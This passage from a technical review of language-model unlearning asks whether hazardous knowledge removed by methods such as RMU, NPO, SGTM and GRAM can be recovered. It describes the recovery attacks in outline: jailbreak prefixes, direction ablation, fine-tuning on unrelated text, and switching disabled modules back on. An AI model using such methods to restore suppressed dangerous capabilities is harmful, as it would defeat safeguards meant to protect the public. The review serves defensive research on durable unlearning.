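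This supports their explanation, but not for every method. With NPO, Llama reached only 18% without the penalty, close to the figure with it. The penalty also gave less protection when retraining used more data. Retraining Qwen on 30% of the forget set raised its accuracy to 29% despite the penalty. Guessing on this benchmark gives about 33%, so the 48% shows that some knowledge returned, but the figures below 33% don't.

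*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports a simpler case of the same gap between output and knowledge. Ablating one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but it could still understand the language. Someone who tested the model only by asking it to write French could have concluded that it no longer knew the language.

### Hidden knowledge or a broken model?

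Failure to recover knowledge does not always show that it has been erased. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to the model Yi-6B over 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on this material, the forget set, fell from 78.9% to zero. Rephrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt or showing five examples from the forget set raised it to no more than 0.03%. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, did not help either, although earlier work had found that it could bring back unlearned material. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set restored accuracy to 78.2%.

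The treatment left the model hardly able to answer anything, so no prompt could have drawn out the forgotten material. The prompts' failure therefore does not show that the knowledge was especially well hidden. Even a slightly gentler version of the treatment cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%, and on school mathematics problems from 39.6% to zero.

Xu and colleagues then varied the data they retrained on. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, with the amount of retraining data shown as a share of the forget set's size.

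| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text could not have taught the model the forgotten documents, so the recovery in the last column must come from something still in the weights. That may have been mainly a general ability to handle scientific writing and code, which a model that had never seen these documents would also have. Xu and colleagues did not include such a model for comparison.

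Relearning failed after the harshest unlearning, but the model was ruined. Its accuracy recovered to only 2.1% on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set. A developer wants permanent forgetting with everything else intact. A method that edits only selected weights came nearest to this. It reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retain set had dropped by 14 points, and Xu and colleagues did not retrain this model on forget-set examples. In their main experiments, a tenth of those examples had been enough to undo unlearning.

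They did find a warning sign that can be measured without retraining the model. It is how far the average activation in each layer has moved along the original model's two main directions of variation. In gradient-ascent models that later recovered, this distance averaged about 10 to 12 on the forget set, compared with about 133 in those that never recovered. Accuracy before retraining was very low in both groups and did not clearly separate them.

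*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that apparent resistance can be damage. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions on a body of text are to each weight, using the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the text. It then calculates how much the pattern of sensitivities changes after unlearning for three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring material the model should keep, and general text. If the pattern changes about as much for general text as for the forget set, the method has changed the model everywhere.

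They then put 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B through the same relearning attack and recorded how much accuracy returned on WMDP.

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on the forget set, small on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

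The first group regained nothing because those models hadn't forgotten anything, while the last group regained almost nothing because gradient ascent had made the models collapse, raising their perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text about a thousandfold. A developer who looked only at the gain after relearning would rank these two groups as the most secure.

Ataee and Triantafillou report that RMU cut accuracy by 48% and that gradient ascent cut it by 55%, to the level of guessing. Those figures imply that accuracy was originally about 56% and that RMU lowered it by about 27 points. The RMU model regained 27 points after the attack, so the attack restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

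These results also weaken the earlier hope that gradient ascent could produce deep unlearning. When models unlearned this way resisted relearning, gradient ascent had broken them, and unlearning with NPO, which avoids that collapse, could be reversed. The same method can also fall into different categories in different models. RMU's effect was mostly local in Llama 3.1 8B but negligible in Qwen3-32B, so a developer has to test each unlearned model separately.

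### Is relearning just new learning?

Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests teach the model substantial new information, which can hide how well unlearning worked. This objection clearly applies to retraining a model on the forget set and then testing it on the same material. Some of the models that Xu and colleagues retrained this way scored 83.8% on the forget set, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reorganized the models in a useful way, but extra training on the test material would also explain the higher scores.

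Comparisons with models that never had the data help show whether relearning recovers hidden knowledge or teaches it again. Deeb and Roger's control for birthdays is one such comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes another on TOFU, comparing how quickly unlearned models relearn the forgotten facts with how quickly a model retrained without those facts learns them. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the facts rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed recovery but did not match the retrained model. If relearning were only new learning, all of these models should have learned the facts at about the same speed, unless unlearning had made them easier or harder to train.

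The objection does not apply to recovery without training. Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's original accuracy by ablating directions in the model. They used questions on the hazardous subjects to find those directions, but they did not train the model on the questions or change its weights. The evidence for NPO is more mixed. Ablation restored only about half of the accuracy above guessing, so NPO may have erased some of the knowledge or hidden it in a way that ablation could not reverse.

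Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, so any gain did not come merely from forgetting more at the start. On two datasets, adding its technique lowered accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own method and a strong rival were still less effective when the attacker fine-tuned on the forget set. Because that attack supplies the forgotten answers, the result could reflect either hidden knowledge or new learning.

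A clean test is harder to design for dispositions. Deeb and Roger's approach needs facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and they note that it does not extend to skills such as coding. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the other attacks to toxicity. Its relearning tests use either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless examples are more informative because a model could newly learn toxicity from the toxic ones.

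### What access does recovery require?

RMU's developers designed it to withstand people who can only send prompts, and it often does. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods and found RMU robust to simple prompt attacks, while models treated with another method, ELM, reached 57.3% accuracy when the prompt included irrelevant filler text. Łucki and colleagues' optimized prefixes are also text, but they used the model's weights to search for them. Someone with a copy of the weights could do the same and then use the prefix on a hosted version of the model.

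Hu and colleagues say that customers of fine-tuning services are among those who could carry out relearning attacks. A provider could reject training data about dangerous subjects, but that would not stop relearning from background articles or unrelated text. The provider could also filter prompts after fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple defence.

Ablation and pruning need the weights. In their main ablation, Łucki and colleagues also assumed access to the original model, or to an equivalent one made by fine-tuning the protection away, though they developed a version that needs neither. If a developer has already released the original weights, an attacker can use the older model instead of reversing the unlearning. Unlearning before an open release can protect only knowledge that is not already available in another version of the model, and only if the protection survives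 the ablation and fine-tuning that any downloader can attempt.

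## Does knowing where knowledge is stored help to erase it?

Most unlearning methods change whichever weights lower their loss, which often suppresses a fact without removing it. If developers could find the weights that hold the fact, they might be able to remove it by changing only those. Researchers have tested this idea since 2023, and the results depend heavily on whether they looked at the model's answers right after the edit or at what it could relearn.

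### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested it with causal tracing, a common way to locate a fact. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the subject, which in this case cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run back into a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is

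(probability of the right answer with the clean activations restored) − (probability with noise alone)

A large effect means that those layers carry information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, which edits a single feed-forward matrix, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated the edit at different layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was large. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

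One reason for caution is that tracing had little variation to explain, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. Success varied more in these tests, and tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information passes through the model as it runs, but that isn't necessarily the best place to change the answer.

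### Random weights work as well

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found much the same for unlearning. They worked with value vectors, the fixed vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. They used each of three published localization methods to select the 10% of value vectors most relevant to the TOFU facts, then changed only those with NPO. Choosing 10% at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods, in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

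To rule out the possibility that the three methods had picked the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues chose where to store the facts. They fine-tuned a model on the facts to keep, then trained it on the facts to forget while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then ran unlearning on those facts twice, once changing the vectors that held them and once changing a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the vectors that held the facts had no significant advantage. With NPO in Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for those vectors and 0.625 for the others.

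They also trained each set of vectors to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the facts to forget. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

So a developer can change a model's outputs without changing the weights that store the knowledge. But changing other vectors may only cancel what the storing vectors contribute, as the suppressing neurons that Yang and colleagues found do. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention without retraining the models, so their results can't show whether the facts would have been easier to recover after an edit to the wrong vectors.

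### Planting knowledge in known weights

Outside experiments like this, nobody knows exactly where a model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to check a localization method against another attribution method, which estimates how much each weight contributes. The two methods could pick the same weights and both be wrong. A successful edit is not good evidence for a location either, because edits in other places also succeed.

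LACUNA avoids the problem by choosing where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. Boglioni and colleagues taught OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. With only 1% or 2% per group, the models failed to memorize enough. Text about a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, updated all the weights. Three groups supplied the details to be erased (the forget set) and three the details to be kept (the retain set).

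The researchers then scored how well each unlearning method targeted the forget groups' weights. The score is the probability that a random weight from those groups shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested three existing methods: SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model; AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME; and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to edit. They also tested an "oracle", which applies gradient difference only to the correct weights. The table gives ranges over four kinds of personal detail, except in the third column, which covers only email addresses.

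| Method | Localization score, both models | Email text still reproduced, 1B model | Change in MMLU, 7B model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63% | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 to 0.501 | 37% | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 to 0.516 | 18% | −30.8 to −25.1 |
| Oracle | 0.910 to 0.915 | 2% | −1.5 to +0.7 |

None of the existing methods did much better than chance, including the two designed to localize first. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other invented people and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had a detail leaked at least once in 200 attempts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

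The localization scores predict resistance poorly, although Boglioni and colleagues take these results as evidence that precision leads to real erasure. SimNPO was far more resistant than AlphaEdit, although their scores differed by less than 0.02. For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, despite a localization score of 0.500. The AlphaEdit model had also forgotten much less to begin with, so some of what it leaked had never been forgotten. SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model may partly reflect damage, since that model lost a lot of general knowledge.

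The case for precision therefore rests almost entirely on the oracle, which also used a different loss from the other methods. A fairer control would apply the oracle's loss to the same number of wrong weights and then run the same attack. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong weights, but only Boglioni and colleagues ran an attack, and they did not include that comparison. The oracle does show that even a simple method can erase knowledge thoroughly, with few side effects, when the location is known.

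### Aiming at the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help if it finds the right stage of recall. When a model completes "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", some feed-forward layers first add the sport to its representation of the name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to pick the extraction stage, which the model uses for many facts. Editing that stage can stop the model from answering one form of the question, but the fact remains in the activations and can be recovered with another question format or some retraining.

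To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They edited those layers in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that 16 or 64 athletes appeared to play a different sport. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half these athletes and tested it on the rest. Retraining recovered about 20% of the lost information, compared with as much as 63% when they used causal tracing to choose where to edit. After the edits based on tracing, probes in early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly.

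The relearning result comes from only one task, with three possible sports. On the other tasks, the facts were either too easy to relearn or didn't return under any method, so the comparison was uninformative. Still, the sports result is direct evidence that two ways of choosing where to edit can differ greatly in how much of the erased knowledge returns.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports similar evidence. It identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

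### Locating a hazardous capability

The experiments above mostly concern single facts. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, try to localize whole areas of hazardous knowledge with a method called LOCUS. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations between the two, one module at a time. A module's score is

C = (drop in the answer score when harmless activations replace hazardous ones) + β × (rise when hazardous activations replace harmless ones)

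The first term tests necessity and the second tests sufficiency, with β setting the weight of the second. Within the highest-scoring modules, LOCUS finds the main directions that separate the two kinds of question. It excludes any part of those directions that general abilities also use, then edits the weights to suppress the rest. It then does some further unlearning, changing only a small share of the weights and only in ways that should have little effect on other abilities.

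In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS reduced average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model reduced accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. After LOCUS, the model still had more than a third of its original advantage over guessing.

The capability was only partly concentrated. In the three models tested, the top fifth of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total causal effect, and the rest was spread across many modules with smaller effects. In Qwen, letting LOCUS edit 1% of the parameters lowered accuracy to 41.2%. Raising the limit to 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points and reduced retained performance from 96.1% to 91.8%.

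Das and Roy also compared how models recovered when all of them started at about 40% accuracy. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly than the others under strong steering and in the later stages of relearning, but its accuracy still rose substantially. They say LOCUS delays recovery but does not prevent it. Their main comparisons are with methods that do not localize, and LOCUS also changes how the model unlearns, so the slower recovery may not come from localization alone.

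Where a capability is stored may matter less than how much its representations overlap with those of the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Under all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations lost more of the target knowledge for the same damage to other knowledge.

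### Why relearning restores the largest changes first

The edits that best resist relearning may be in directions that a search would normally miss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* first collects a model's activations on the forget set and finds their principal components, which are orthogonal directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

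Unlearning moves the activations mostly along the dominant components, because that is where its gradients are largest. Relearning has large gradients in the same directions, so it undoes those changes first. Under a linear approximation, the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k is

recovery = 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and that cT = 0.03. Relearning then reverses 1 − e⁻³ = 95% of the change along the first but only 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰³ = 3% along the second. It would need 100 times as many steps to reverse 95% of the change along the second.

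More retraining steps may not be enough to recover facts missing from the attacker's examples. Dominant components tend to carry features that many texts on a subject share, so retraining on some facts also restores what the model needs for others. Minor components carry details specific to each text. Gradients from different examples largely cancel out along these components, so retraining on the attacker's examples does little to restore the details of other facts.

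The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant part of each activation before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − (h · v₀)v₀ − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · v_{K−1})v_{K−1}

Here v₀ is the direction of the average activation and the other vectors are the top principal components. The loss depends only on what is left after these directions are removed, so training has to make its changes there.

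The table shows accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B before and after Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which here held out 20% of the facts. The base method pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant components out of the weight updates instead of out of the loss.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
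| Base method | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| Base + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| Base + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| Base + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from CIR. This still fits the explanation, since CIR also avoids the dominant components. Among models that had forgotten to a similar degree, adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. But the test sets were very small. The biology test used a fifth of the full set, about 29 questions, so the difference there is roughly one question. On cybersecurity, adding a technique that trains the model to tolerate small changes to its weights worked better than adding MCU, lowering CIR's accuracy after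 the attack to 28.5%.

A control experiment supports subtracting the dominant directions. On cybersecurity, this left accuracy after the attack at 31.6%, compared with 37% to 38% for the same number of random directions or lower-ranked components. The researchers also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU and from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone. An attacker who has the original model would not need this attack, but the result suggests that MCU leaves less behind that retraining can use.

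### Visible directions and recoverable knowledge

Causal tracing ranks parts of a model by their effect on the answer, and principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Either method can find something large enough to monitor or steer, but neither measures what would help the model recover the knowledge after an edit. Retraining may even restore a prominent direction first. A developer who wants to eliminate knowledge should therefore compare possible edits by how much of it the model relearns afterwards, not by how strongly each location affects its current answers.

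Knowledge may also not be stored in a compact location. Orgad and colleagues found in their pruning experiments that factual knowledge did not separate cleanly from other abilities, and LACUNA's knowledge sits in known weights only because the researchers put it there. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights during training.

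## Can dangerous knowledge be confined during pretraining and then deleted?

A developer who chooses where a model stores knowledge of a subject does not have to search for it later. Since 2024, several teams have built small models that confine knowledge of an unwanted subject to a reserved part of the network, which the developer then deletes. The method is only worth using if it works about as well as data filtering.

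### How well does filtering work?

To filter dual-use biology out of training data, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter of their two filters removed every flagged document, 8% or 9% of the total. The milder one used a small classifier to restore about half of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

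Circuit breaking fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject, much as RMU does. Models trained this way held up against prompts about as well as the filtered models did. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the subject did not change. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the model from learning it.

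The filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning is less impressive in practice. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP benchmark's data and questions cost its developers more than $200,000.

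O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models can use information in the prompt by generating 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract of a particular paper and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They note that people who can search for such papers could read them without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the hard part is applying the paper, which these questions did not test.

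Filtering individual tokens is a more precise way to remove a subject than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. During training, they replaced each token that a classifier had marked as medical with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Token filtering was also harder to reverse. It took 13 times as many tokens of medical text to undo as the unlearning method RMU, while document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Matching "a filtered model" may therefore be a fairly weak standard if the filtering removed whole documents.

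Both kinds of filtering depend on good labels. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer has to choose between losing useful text and letting dangerous text through.

### Routing a subject to a reserved part

Gradient routing is meant to ease that choice. The model trains on all the text, but the developer controls which weights learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and found that its effects extended beyond the text they had marked. In one experiment, they confined learning to a single dimension of the residual stream whenever the next word was "California". After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words.

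They call this effect absorption. It is useful when a developer has labelled only some of the dangerous text, but the Oregon case suggests that it could also absorb related knowledge the developer wants to keep.

A small calculation shows why absorption might happen. Suppose the reserved part contributes a to a prediction, the rest of the model contributes b, and the correct value is 1. The loss is

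L = ½(1 − a − b)²

and its gradient with respect to b is −(1 − a − b), so the rest of the model learns only while an error remains. If both parts start at 0 and learn at the same rate, each ends at 0.5. But suppose labelled examples have already raised a to 0.9. Unlabelled examples then have an error of only 0.1 left to correct, and the two parts end at 0.95 and 0.05. Deleting the reserved part leaves a twentieth of the knowledge instead of half. A filtered model has no reserved part, so any examples the filter missed would push b all the way to 1.

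In the first tests on hazardous biology, deletion damaged general ability more than the target knowledge. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two documents about hazardous biology, the loss on that subject was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

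Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Shilov and colleagues developed, prepares the model for the deletion. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Active | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |
| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | Everything except the reserved part |

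The first rule keeps labelled dangerous text from changing the rest of the model. The second puts no restriction on unlabelled text, so the method relies on absorption to sort what the model learns from it. The third trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

To measure how well absorption works, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) in their bilingual experiment unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, all of it would have leaked. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and two languages are probably easier to separate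 than biology and medicine.

The researchers also looked at which weights change when the model trains on unlabelled text. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part, as the absorption account predicts. But it changed the rest of the model almost as strongly as English text did, so the leakage test is the better evidence.

### The Wikipedia test

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so articles filed under other topics still contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much fine-tuning each treated model needed before it predicted biology text as well as an untreated model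 did.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Undoing SGTM therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the untreated model was trained on, while undoing RMU took about a tenth as much. SGTM also matched the strict filter without discarding the articles on medicine and chemistry.

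SGTM slows general learning, which Shilov and colleagues estimate is equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of training compute. Some of its resistance to relearning could therefore come from the model being slightly weaker. To check, they compared it with filtered models that had stopped training early and were equally weak on general text. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered no more slowly than the early-stopped model with the weak filter. The safest reading is that SGTM is about as durable as filtering out the biology articles. All these results are based on how well the models predict text, because the models were too small for tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP.

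### Several versions from one training run

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

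where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the module for the first subject, and m₁ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core gets used to working both with and without the modules.

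In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on a subject. A model with a ratio of 0.6 predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model that was never trained on virology can score well above zero, because much of the text in a virology paper is general scientific English.

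With a subject's module off, GRAM scored about the same as a model whose training data had excluded that subject. The core had learned from half of the batches on these subjects, so the modules must have absorbed most of the subject-specific knowledge. Fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens restored little more of that knowledge in GRAM than in the filtered models, but it mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible. This attack was much smaller than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used 305 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger one would partly succeed even against filtering.

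GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when labels were removed at random from half of the training data. The compute ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. The filter let unlabelled text on these subjects through as ordinary text. GRAM trained on it with every module switched on, and the relevant module seems to have absorbed much of it. The advantage could be smaller in practice, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, and those may be the ones least like the labelled examples.

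A single training run also yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model if it has four modules that can each be on or off. Filtering would need 16 separate runs. Roland and colleagues confirmed that virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although no more than one had ever been on at a time during training with full labels.

A simpler method did just as well in the main test. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and when half the labels were missing, this method did no better than filtering. A developer who has good labels and only wants a public model without virology gains little from either method over ordinary filtering. Confining a subject to a module helps when labels are poor, or when some users should have a version that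 includes the subject.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a single run at each of the two largest. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models as size increased. But larger models still predicted text on the deleted subjects better than smaller ones did, and a model's absolute ability matters more to a potential victim than how it compares with an ordinary model of the same size.

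Larger models also recovered less after fine-tuning, but the attack used the same 0.5 million tokens at every size, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to catch up completely. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute.

Anthropic collaborated on the work but does not use GRAM in any production model. The researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and this training could weaken the separation between the core and the modules. Deleting a module before this training would avoid that problem, but the developer would then have to train each version separately. Switching the module off is not enough for a public release, because Roland and colleagues restored a capability to its full level just by turning the module's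 output back up.

### Removing a single source

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which becomes impractical with thousands of subjects. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let different sources share neurons instead in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool is inactive when the model trains on that article.

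The shared neurons learn facts that recur in many articles. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own 100 neurons, where training on other articles interferes less. Once those neurons predict the fact, the shared neurons have little error left to learn from, as in the calculation above.

Ghosal and colleagues removed an article by switching off its neurons and using those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without it. In a second experiment, they treated the Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web text. When they switched that source off and fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it learned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen them. The same fine-tuning reversed unlearning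 by negative preference optimization (NPO) within 10 steps.

These experiments switched neurons off but left their weights in place. Anyone with the file could switch them on again, so a public release would require permanent deletion, which affects other articles too. Deleting one article zeroes 1/80 of the pool. Deleting 100 unrelated articles would leave (79/80)¹⁰⁰, or about 28%, of the pool, and a dangerous subject could easily span more articles than that. So a developer who may need to delete a whole subject would have to define it as a single source before training, as was done with the Harry Potter books.

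### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

All the methods described so far require the developer to decide, before or during pretraining, what to remove. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, can start from a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that imitation alone does not erase knowledge a model already has. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

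A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model had kept traces of Korean that did not show in its outputs, while the third model could learn only what those outputs conveyed.

A developer who needs unlearning won't usually have a clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean with three ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each result into a fresh model. In every case the fresh model relearned Korean more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract, although the benefit was smaller when the initial unlearning had worked badly.

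Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

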